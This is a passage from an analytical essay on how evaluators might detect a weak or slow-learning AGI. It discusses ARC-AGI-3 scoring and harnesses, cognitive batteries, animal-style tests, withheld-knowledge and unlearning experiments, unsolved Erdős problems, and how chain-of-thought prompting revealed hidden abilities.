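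The high scores may also come from training on similar puzzles. The foundation keeps the puzzles for its official tests secret, but they resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. *ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation believes something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

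This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, which is plausible for any puzzle set published online in 2019. It doesn't show how much of the score came from that exposure. An evaluator who doesn't know how much did can't give the score a high likelihood ratio, because a system without general intelligence might have reached the same score by training on similar puzzles.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a different criticism, that the puzzles have a very specific structure. Each has a single correct answer, and the solver must find the simplest rule. A system could do very well on these puzzles and still fail when the evidence is messy or several answers are acceptable. The paper also quotes Chollet's warning, made when o3 did well on his benchmark, that it is "not an acid test for AGI".

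### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and tried not to imitate existing games.

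The foundation also designed the secret games to be different from the 25 public ones, and harder. Practising on the public games should therefore help less than practice did with the grids.

To set a human standard, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. (ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number as 458.) About ten people tried each game once, for up to 30 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of those people finished every level.

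The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. In ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games, people finished all the levels in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. In the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto says that humans reliably score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with these records.

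A system's score depends on how many actions it takes. For each level, the formula divides the median number of actions among the people who completed it by the number the system took, and squares the result, with a small bonus for beating the human median. A system that takes twice the human median scores 25% on that level, and one that takes ten times the median scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise in equal steps from 1/15 for the first to 5/15 for the last. A system that finishes only the first three levels, taking twice the human median on each, gets 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10%.

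momom2, a forum commenter, called the claim of full human success and almost no AI success "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measure to produce the contrast. That's too harsh, since the foundation published both the formula and the replays from the public games. It also loosened the standard in April 2026, when it replaced the second-best human with the median one. But the median leaves out everyone who failed the level, so it describes a fairly successful player.

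For someone looking for a weak AGI, the scoring has a more serious drawback. To save money, the official test stops a system that has taken five times the human number of actions on a level. The slow learner needs ten times as many lessons as a person. If it also needed ten times as many actions, it would score zero on every level, exactly like a system that couldn't learn the game at all. Even with no limit it would get only 1%. (Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action, so a slow learner might compensate by thinking harder, if it had the computing power.)

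The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so a weak AGI doesn't qualify. Its formula is sensible for finding the gap between AI and people, but it discards the information an evaluator would need to find a slow general learner below the human level.

### How the scores rose

In March, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the top score as 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. After the April change in scoring, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. The official scores since then, with those for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol as Alberto gives them, are:

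| Model | Official score |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (at release) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. On the same day, ARC Prize published another result for Astra, 99.9%, from a harness called the Provider Adapter. The news site EconoTimes was still reporting both figures on 28 October 2026.

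The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. Under the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes and loses the private reasoning behind each move. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning. When the record gets too long, it replaces the older parts with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

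| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its memory intact, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Without it, the model scored more than 30 points lower, even at maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

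OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and summarise old material. OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score on those games at 48%. The company has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

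Some harnesses raise a model's score unfairly. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around Opus 4.6 for a few of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as evidence that much of the improvement came from strategies the human designers had tailored to particular games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. OpenAI's settings are of the kind he accepts.

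The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing systems with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize still wants the Standard harness, both to treat all developers' models alike and because it believes a future AGI should cope under those conditions. An evaluator worried about missing an AGI should want both results, because the difference between them shows how much a shortage of memory lowered the score, and a weak AGI might be short of memory.

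Poor perception, like poor memory, can hide ability. The models receive each picture as text, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) is subtitled "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception isn't the obstacle, since a model with the right strategy could win some games from the same text. This shows that a model can read the text well enough to follow a strategy in those games, but discovering one may require better perception. A low score could therefore come from a lack of general intelligence, poor perception, poor memory or slow learning.

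### What a high score leaves open

ARC Prize found that Astra at maximum effort, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. Astra also created a compact notation for each game to record the objects, rules and unfinished plans. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which is correct when it uses the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize regards this as real progress towards generalisation but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. Each game has a fixed format, rules that involve no chance, and a definite goal, whereas problems outside the test often have none of these.

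Developers could also have trained their models for this type of game. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning for Opus 5's jump to 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public. It also reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, level with two other leading models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. It improved on Opus 4.8 much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor in one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

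Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. One game is weak evidence, and a model's performance can vary between attempts. But this is the right kind of comparison, because a system that had become better at learning in general should improve on both sets of games, whereas one that had practised the genre should improve mostly on games with common mechanics. A private test by someone unconnected to the benchmark is more useful for telling these apart than another point on the official score.

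Astra finished almost every secret game, in fewer moves than most of the people who finished them. This is stronger evidence of flexible learning than any result from the static grids, though Opus 5's record doesn't show how Astra did it. The evidence would be much stronger if the evaluator could count the similar games in Astra's training.

ARC Prize found that a leading model tended either to fail to grasp a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in the games they won. The slow learner would finish many games, but only after far more exploration than anyone else needed. The results are some evidence that these models are not slow learners of that kind, but the evidence is weak because the official limit on actions would have cut off the runs that needed the most actions to succeed.

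### Batteries of abilities

Another approach borrows from the tests that psychologists give to people. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human cognitive abilities in three layers. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities are at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from the theory, including smell, touch and coordination, which a system without a body doesn't need.

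Out of a possible 10% for each ability, GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
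| Total | 27% | 57% |

On-the-spot reasoning corresponds to fluid intelligence, and general knowledge to crystallised intelligence. GPT-4 scored 0 for reasoning and 8 for knowledge, which matches what Ruthenis said about language models in spring 2023, that they had plenty of crystallised intelligence and no fluid intelligence. GPT-5's score of 7 for reasoning is evidence that his description was out of date two years later, unless the model had practised that kind of question. One of his commenters had predicted a modest amount of fluid intelligence that would grow gradually, but two models are too few to establish whether the growth was gradual.

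The equal weights are a choice, and they hide differences that matter for generality. Perfect hearing adds as much to the total as perfect reasoning, though a deaf person's intelligence is no less general. A weak AGI with a bad memory and poor eyesight could easily score below a drilled system with vast knowledge.

Using a theory of human abilities to test machines also raises a problem. People who do well on one of these abilities tend to do well on the others, which is why psychologists put general intelligence at the top of the theory. But a developer can train a model heavily in mathematics without improving its long-term memory, as GPT-5's marks suggest. High scores may therefore be weaker evidence of a common cause in a model than in a person.

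Burnell and colleagues score their ten faculties separately instead of combining them into a single total. The faculties include learning, problem solving, attention, metacognition (knowing what you know) and social cognition. Scoring learning separately is an improvement, because learning is what distinguishes a slow learner from a system that has been drilled. But the work is mainly a plan for measurement. When Google announced the plan in March 2026, it also launched a public competition to build the tests, because Burnell and colleagues thought too few good ones existed.

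### Tests built for animals and children

A test for adults gives little information about a system far below adult level. Psychologists who study animals and young children have the same problem, and their methods can detect much simpler abilities.

The Animal-AI Environment, which Benjamin Beyret and colleagues released in 2019, adapts experiments from animal psychology for AI agents. An agent moves around a simulated arena looking for food. In some tasks, it must move away from visible food to get round a transparent barrier. In others, the food disappears behind a wall, and the agent has to behave as if the food still exists.

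Animal psychologists are used to subjects that pass a test for the wrong reason. An animal might find hidden food by going wherever it last saw something move, so the experimenter can arrange the walls to make this habit lead to the wrong place. Each variation rules out another shortcut, and an animal that passes them all is more likely to understand that hidden objects continue to exist. Evaluators can use this method with a language model without putting it in an arena.

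In 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 AI agents in the environment. The agents were about as good as the children at basic navigation, but much worse than them at taking detours and keeping track of hidden objects. Both groups did badly at using tools. The agents were small and trained to move around the arena, so the results are not evidence about the language models of 2026. But they show that a test can produce different scores for different abilities well below the adult level.

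BabyVision tests language models that accept images on 388 visual puzzles, including mazes and tangled lines to follow from one end to the other. *VISTA* (2026) reports that 16 adults, all with degrees, got 95.0% of the mazes and 89.5% of the line puzzles right. These scores leave plenty of room on the scale for results below adult level, but to interpret a model's score in that range, an evaluator also needs results from children of different ages.

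Neither passing nor failing such tests would show whether a system is a weak AGI. Many animals can find hidden food, and if Ruthenis is right, none of them has general intelligence. A system might also be able to learn almost anything and still be unable to steer through a maze.

A better test for the slow learner would combine the easy starting point of these experiments with the invented rules of ARC-AGI-3. The evaluator would let a system practise one unfamiliar game for as long as it kept improving, let it keep what it had learned, and plot its progress. Then the evaluator would change the rules so that the most obvious tricks no longer worked, and start again. The slow learner's curve should keep rising across many different games, even if it took hundreds of attempts to reach a poor standard. A drilled system should start well where a game resembles its training and stay flat elsewhere.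 Such a test would cost much more than an ordinary benchmark, and the evaluator would still have to guess which games the training had covered.

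## Tests that withhold knowledge and ask for its rediscovery

In a withheld-knowledge test, the developer keeps a discovery out of the training data, and the evaluator checks whether the model can make that discovery itself. An evaluator who tests a model on invented games has to guess whether its training covered anything similar. Controlling what the model learns would remove some of that guesswork.

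### Two designs and a dilemma

Ruthenis and one of his commenters each described a version of this test in 2023. In Ruthenis's version, the developer trains a model on everything people knew up to a certain date and asks it to make the discoveries that came afterwards. The commenter suggested removing a whole field from the training data, such as complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems require. The evaluator would then pose the problems that led people to create the field and see whether the model could reinvent it.

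Ruthenis thought his own version of the test faced a dilemma. If the interval after the cutoff is short, the training text probably already contains most of the thinking behind each discovery, and the model may only have to combine a few known ideas. If the interval is long, say from 1940 to 2020, combining known ideas won't be enough. But most people couldn't make eighty years of discoveries either, so a weak AGI would fail. Only a genius would pass, and Ruthenis thought an artificial genius would already be able to kill everyone.

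Short intervals are a problem because a language model has read so much. Suppose that explaining how a wound heals requires an equation physicists use for the flow of heat. Few biologists know the equation, so a biologist might have to work it out from first principles, which takes invention. A language model has read about both wounds and heat, so it might only need to apply the existing equation to the wound. A discovery that would be good evidence of general intelligence in the biologist would therefore be poor evidence of it in the model.

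This is a good reason to distrust a single rediscovery, but combining ideas is harder than this makes it sound. A model that knew a million ideas could form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all useless. Finding the right pair takes some judgement, although a drilled system might have learned from millions of scientific papers which kinds of combination tend to work.

Ruthenis accepts that some discoveries should be too hard to make by simply combining known ideas, yet possible without dangerous genius. He doubts that anyone would know how to choose them. The number of years is a poor guide, as the history of relativity shows.

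Einstein finished his paper on special relativity in June 1905. According to *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (2026), short German publications had by then restated central parts of Hendrik Lorentz's theory, and some were available in Bern, where Einstein lived. An acquaintance named Sauter remembered Einstein's joy when he noticed that his results agreed with Lorentz's formulae. A model trained on text up to 1904 might therefore produce the right formulae by rearranging Lorentz's work, without Einstein's new understanding of time. An evaluator who checked only the formulae would wrongly count this as a rediscovery.

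General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, was a much bigger step and one of the hardest discoveries in physics. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive the theory, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses the same theory to argue that language models cannot invent new explanations, though they are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at proving things. Einstein had very little observational data, so Zahavy doubts that finding patterns in data could have led him to the theory. If that is right, it would be hard to dismiss a model that passed Hassabis's test as just cleverly recombining existing ideas. The test would also check whether models really lack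 the ability to invent explanations.

A pass would be very convincing if the training text contained nothing written after 1911. But nearly everyone alive in 1911 would have failed the test, and nearly every weak AGI would fail it too.

The commenter's design has an advantage here because a field contains easy ideas as well as hard ones. An evaluator could begin by asking why one way of sorting a list slows down much more than another as the list gets longer. A weak AGI might work out how to measure this even if it could never prove the field's famous theorems. However, it is difficult to remove the field from the training data. Remarks about how long programs take to run appear in textbooks, manuals and forum posts on every part of computing, and any that a developer missed would be clues.

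### What a pass and a failure are worth

An example with invented numbers shows why such a difficult test might still be worth building. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 10% chance of being a weak AGI, and can give it either an ordinary test or one that withholds knowledge of a field.

| | Weak AGIs that pass | Other systems that pass | Chance of AGI after a pass | Chance of AGI after a failure |
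|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 60% | 40% | 14% | 7% |
| Withheld-field test | 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |

The last two columns come from multiplying the prior odds, 1 to 9, by the likelihood ratio of each result:

Ordinary test, pass: 1/9 × 60/40 = 1/6, or about 14%

Ordinary test, failure: 1/9 × 40/60 = 2/27, or about 7%

Withheld-field test, pass: 1/9 × 50/5 = 10/9, or about 53%

Withheld-field test, failure: 1/9 × 50/95 = 10/171, or about 5.5%

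An evaluator learns far more from a pass on the withheld-field test than from a failure. Few systems without general intelligence pass, so a pass is strong evidence of general intelligence. But half of the weak AGIs fail too, so a failure is only weak evidence against it. With these numbers, only 9.5% of models would pass, so the evaluator should expect a failure.

Failing the test wouldn't justify much relaxation either, because the odds that the model is general would still be about 1 to 17. If a missed detection would do twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, those odds are high enough to justify caution.

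The most important figure is the 5% of other systems that pass. If traces of the missing field let 25% of them pass, the likelihood ratio of a pass would drop from 10 to 2, and a pass would raise the chance that a system is AGI from 10% to only 18%.

### Models trained only on old text

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that telling a model to behave as if it were living in the past didn't hide its later knowledge, though this would be the simplest method. As many as 20% of some models' answers included remarks that revealed the pretence, such as that the model was unfamiliar with something "as of 1914". Further training on period text helped, but human readers could still tell the results from real writing of the time. The later knowledge also stays in the weights, whatever style the model writes in.

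The alternative is to train a new model from scratch on old text alone. Underwood and his co-authors did this on a small scale with books from 1880 to 1914, and called it the only method guaranteed to be free of anachronism. Several groups have since built larger models, but keeping later text out has been harder than that claim implies.

The largest such model is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They used software to filter out documents containing anachronisms, but an earlier version still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his New Deal laws. The released version also contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later information can get in because some documents have the wrong date in their records,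 and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a smaller model called TypewriterLM and checked for leaks more systematically. They collected 2,344 historical events from between 1700 and 2025, and first measured how surprising each model found the descriptions:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

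If a model gave a 100-byte description a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, its surprise would be 1 bit per byte. The historical models' surprise was higher for events from about their cutoff dates onwards, while a modern model's surprise stayed roughly level across the centuries. This suggests that the training text as a whole contains little from after the cutoff dates, but a few leaked events could go unnoticed in an average.

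Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events. In the results below, an answer counts as correct if it gave accurate information beyond what was in the question, even if it got the year wrong.

| Model | End of training text | Earlier events explained | Later events explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
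| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The figures in the last column are low partly because the models have poor recall. TimeCapsuleLLM revealed no events from after its cutoff, but it could explain hardly any from before it. TypewriterLM explained about a fifth of the events before its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events equally well, about 3% of the later events were in its training text (0.6 ÷ 20.3). The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in only a few documents and is therefore harder to recall.

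Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to the way libraries date journals. A catalogue may record the year a journal began, so a volume from decades later can pass a filter for text from before 1913. TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 from such volumes. This is especially worrying for Hassabis's test because scientific journals run for decades and are the most likely place to find general relativity, so a single misdated volume could contain the answer.

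Later knowledge can also enter when developers turn a model into a chat assistant, because they usually train it on example answers written by modern people or models. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers whose words appeared in a source passage from before 1913, apart from common words such as "the". Levine and colleagues began with period material such as etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but then had a modern model, Anthropic's Claude, judge talkie's answers. After this training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles.

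Levine and colleagues suggest asking such models for inventions from after their cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on his imaginary machines, and Chester Carlson's photocopying process, patented in 1942. They report an easier experiment, in which they gave models trained on text from before 1931 some Python programming exercises, with a few sample programs to learn from and 100 attempts at each exercise.

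The models solved a few exercises, and larger models did slightly better. Every correct answer was either one simple line or a small change to one of the samples. In the best example, talkie was given a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but books from before 1931 explain both ciphers and subtraction, so a drilled system could get the same result by applying a familiar routine to unfamiliar symbols. The exercise, like Ruthenis's sum with "vulpnftj", is too easy to distinguish the two kinds of system.

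Failures on harder tasks would not be informative, because these models are weak in general. TypewriterLM correctly answered 43.3% of a set of easy school science questions, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model with little more than half as many weights, answered 77.4%. Much of the old text is also full of scanning errors. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on copies typed by people.

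The supply of old text limits how capable a model this method can test. Levine and colleagues think they can collect over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A later cutoff would provide more text but leave fewer discoveries to ask for. A developer worried about its largest model therefore can't just rebuild it with a cutoff of 1911.

### Removing one idea from a finished model

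A researcher can try to remove an idea from an existing model instead of training a new one without it. This is called unlearning, and developers have mostly studied it as a way to delete private, copyrighted or dangerous material. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposed using it as a test of discovery. The researcher would remove a theorem or algorithm along with everything that leads to it, then ask the model to derive it again from permitted starting points.

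It is hard to decide what "everything that leads to it" includes. Yang's list covers paraphrases, intermediate results and longer chains of reasoning from which the model could reconstruct the target. But in mathematics the basic axioms also lead to the theorem, and without them nobody could prove it. The researcher has to choose how much to remove, and that choice sets the difficulty of the test, much as the length of the interval does when the developer cuts the text off at a date.

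Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, using 20 well-known algorithms and three fairly small models. They removed one algorithm at a time from a model by rewarding it for readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. Then they set programming problems that required the algorithm, or something as fast, and gave the model 128 attempts. The model could run its programs, and after a failed submission a copy of the same model suggested what had gone wrong.

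Without hints, none of the three models recovered 9 of the 20 algorithms even once. Before the unlearning, the two models that reason at length before answering could solve almost all the problems. Results for one of those two, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, show how much the algorithms varied:

| Algorithm | Purpose | Answers showing no knowledge of it after unlearning | Success without hints | Success with step-by-step hints |
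|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | find the run of numbers with the largest sum | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | find the shortest routes through a network | 72.1% | 55.5% | 85.9% |
| Moore Vote | find an item that makes up over half of a list | 97.4% | 0% | 100% |
| KMP | find a word in a long text | 95.0% | 0% | 56.2% |
| Strassen | multiply grids of numbers quickly | 100% | 0% | 25.0% |

The model succeeded in over half its attempts to rediscover Dijkstra's algorithm, but more than a quarter of its answers to direct questions still revealed knowledge of the algorithm, so its success may have been partly recall. The result for Kadane's algorithm is better evidence of rediscovery because the model showed no knowledge of that algorithm when asked. However, it still knew many related methods and may have adapted one.

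The Moore Vote result looks more like what a drilled system would produce. The algorithm keeps one candidate and a running count, adding one for each match and subtracting one for each mismatch. Qwen3-4B-Thinking never produced this method in 128 attempts, but wrote a correct program every time once the instructions spelled out the steps. A good human programmer who had never seen the method might also fail to think of it. Zhao and colleagues did not give the problems to people, so we can't tell whether a weak AGI should have passed.

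Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate after unlearning as roughly an upper bound on what the models could invent, because any remaining knowledge would help them. The problem statements could also help. One asked for a method with a particular speed, which revealed that such a method existed, and the original inventors didn't know that. But unlearning can damage a model's other abilities. Gemma-4-12B's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 45.6% after it unlearned one algorithm. This damage could explain some of its failures, so its success rate may not be an upper bound. The Qwen models were damaged much less, and they failed to rediscover the same nine algorithms as Gemma, along with others.

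In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues stopped four models from writing the algorithm's name but left their weights unchanged, so the models lost no knowledge. Success rates still fell by an average of 23 percentage points. The name seems to help a model retrieve a stored method, so ordinary programming scores may partly measure recall even when the model appears to reason its way to a solution.

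Advice after failed attempts raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, but the model recovered no additional algorithms. A slow learner should eventually recover new ones if it gets enough feedback, so this is evidence against the model being a slow learner, though weak evidence because the number of attempts was limited and the model generated the advice itself. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, gave the advice instead, the success rate rose to 36.6%, again with no new algorithms.

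Hints may be the best way out of Ruthenis's dilemma, because the evaluator would no longer have to find a single discovery of exactly the right difficulty. Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of hint, a general idea and a full set of steps. An evaluator could use ten or twenty grades of hint, record how much help a model needed with each algorithm, and give the same hints to students who had not yet learned the algorithm. A weak AGI might need more help than the average student but less than a drilled system.

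### Unsolved problems and unpublished work

A developer cannot train a model on a discovery that nobody has made yet. Unsolved problems therefore withhold the answer even from the largest models, without any filtering or unlearning. Ruthenis argued in 2023 that language models had produced no breakthroughs, but that is no longer true in mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant contributions to mathematical research on their own. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that measures progress in AI.)

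Individual announcements are weak evidence of how often a model succeeds, because developers seldom announce failures. A fixed list of problems corrects this. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved questions associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). To solve one, a system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

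Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) in the first tests. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the problems as solved, with or without AI. None of the models it had tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, which was before any of the problems were solved, so the models could not have memorised the solutions in training.

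This rules out the simplest kind of leak, but a proof may still be a combination of known ideas. A problem might have stayed unsolved because the method it needed was in a part of the literature that a language model had read but the mathematicians working on it didn't know. Models can also practise mathematics easily, since Lean can check their answers automatically. A solved Erdős problem is therefore good evidence of mathematical skill but weaker evidence of general intelligence. Mathematicians could help to separate the two by looking in the proofs for concepts that were not in the earlier literature. Epoch AI links to the proofs and to the full records of its models' attempts where these are public.

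The failures are little evidence that a system isn't a weak AGI, because almost nobody could solve even one of these problems in 72 hours, and we don't conclude from this that people lack general intelligence.

Outside mathematics, it can be hard even to establish what the system was told. Suppose a company announces that its model helped to discover a new enzyme, and a group of biologists reply that they had already studied the enzyme and shared their findings with the model. The model would have received at least a strong hint, and checking its training cutoff would not reveal this. An evaluator would need a full record of the model's training text and of what users and researchers gave it.

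Unpublished research allows a more controlled comparison, because somebody already knows an answer that the model has not seen. An evaluator could give a model the question from a finished but unpublished paper, let it run its own experiments, and ask the paper's authors to judge the result.

A rejection would be hard to interpret, even if the model had done the technical work competently. It could come from a drilled system, which can apply methods it has learned but might struggle to decide what is worth investigating, or from a weak AGI, since a first-year doctoral student might do no better. The evaluator could therefore give the same questions to beginners and have the authors judge all the results without knowing which came from a machine.

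## Abilities found only after release

A model's score depends both on its abilities and on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training used to bring those abilities out. Researchers have found more than once that poor elicitation had hidden much of what a released model could do. Nobody has shown that any of these models was a weak AGI, but the cases are direct evidence of how much an evaluator can miss.

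### Step-by-step prompting

At the start of 2022, even the largest language models were bad at word problems meant for schoolchildren. Evaluators usually showed a model a few solved problems, each with only the final answer, before asking it a new one. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Tested in the usual way, the model answered that the cafeteria now had 27 apples. When the working was added to each solved problem, the model wrote out its own working in the same style, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the answer right.

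They wrote eight solved problems of this kind and tried them on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. They used existing models: Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex.

| Model | Number of weights | Score with answers only | Score with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | presumably 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
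| Codex | not given | 19.7% | 63.1% |

Wei and colleagues did not retrain any of these models. The previous best score, 55%, had required training GPT-3 on such problems and adding a second model to check its answers.

The smallest models usually got worse, because they wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. A researcher who tried the idea on a small, cheap model first might well have given up on it.

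To find out why the working helped, Wei and colleagues tested variations of the method on LaMDA, another Google model. It scored 6.5% with answers only and 14.3% with working. When it wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, it scored 6.4%. When it gave its reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%. The model seems to have had to write out the intermediate results before it could use them.

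A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the solved problems weren't necessary. They added the phrase "Let's think step by step" after each question, and text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, it rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The exact words mattered, as "Let's think" gave 57.5% on MultiArith and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%.

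The original GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, also improved sharply when Kojima and colleagues tested it in the spring of 2022, so its ability had gone largely unmeasured for about two years. The delay was shorter for the other models. The scores above come from a later version of GPT-3 with training data up to June 2021, so it was less than a year old when tested. PaLM was new in 2022.

Reynolds and McDonell had already published a similar phrase in 2021. They suggested telling a model to solve a problem "by splitting it into steps", but they treated this as a trick for one kind of task and did not measure its effect across many. Kojima and colleagues later found that a model given Reynolds and McDonell's phrase scored 72.2% on MultiArith.

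Even people who knew the method could fail to find an ability with it. Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them couldn't write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without the third person's attempt, the team might have reported that the model couldn't reverse a list.

### What better elicitation is worth in training compute

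It is hard to compare a gain of 30 points on one benchmark with a gain of 5 on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the improved elicitation.

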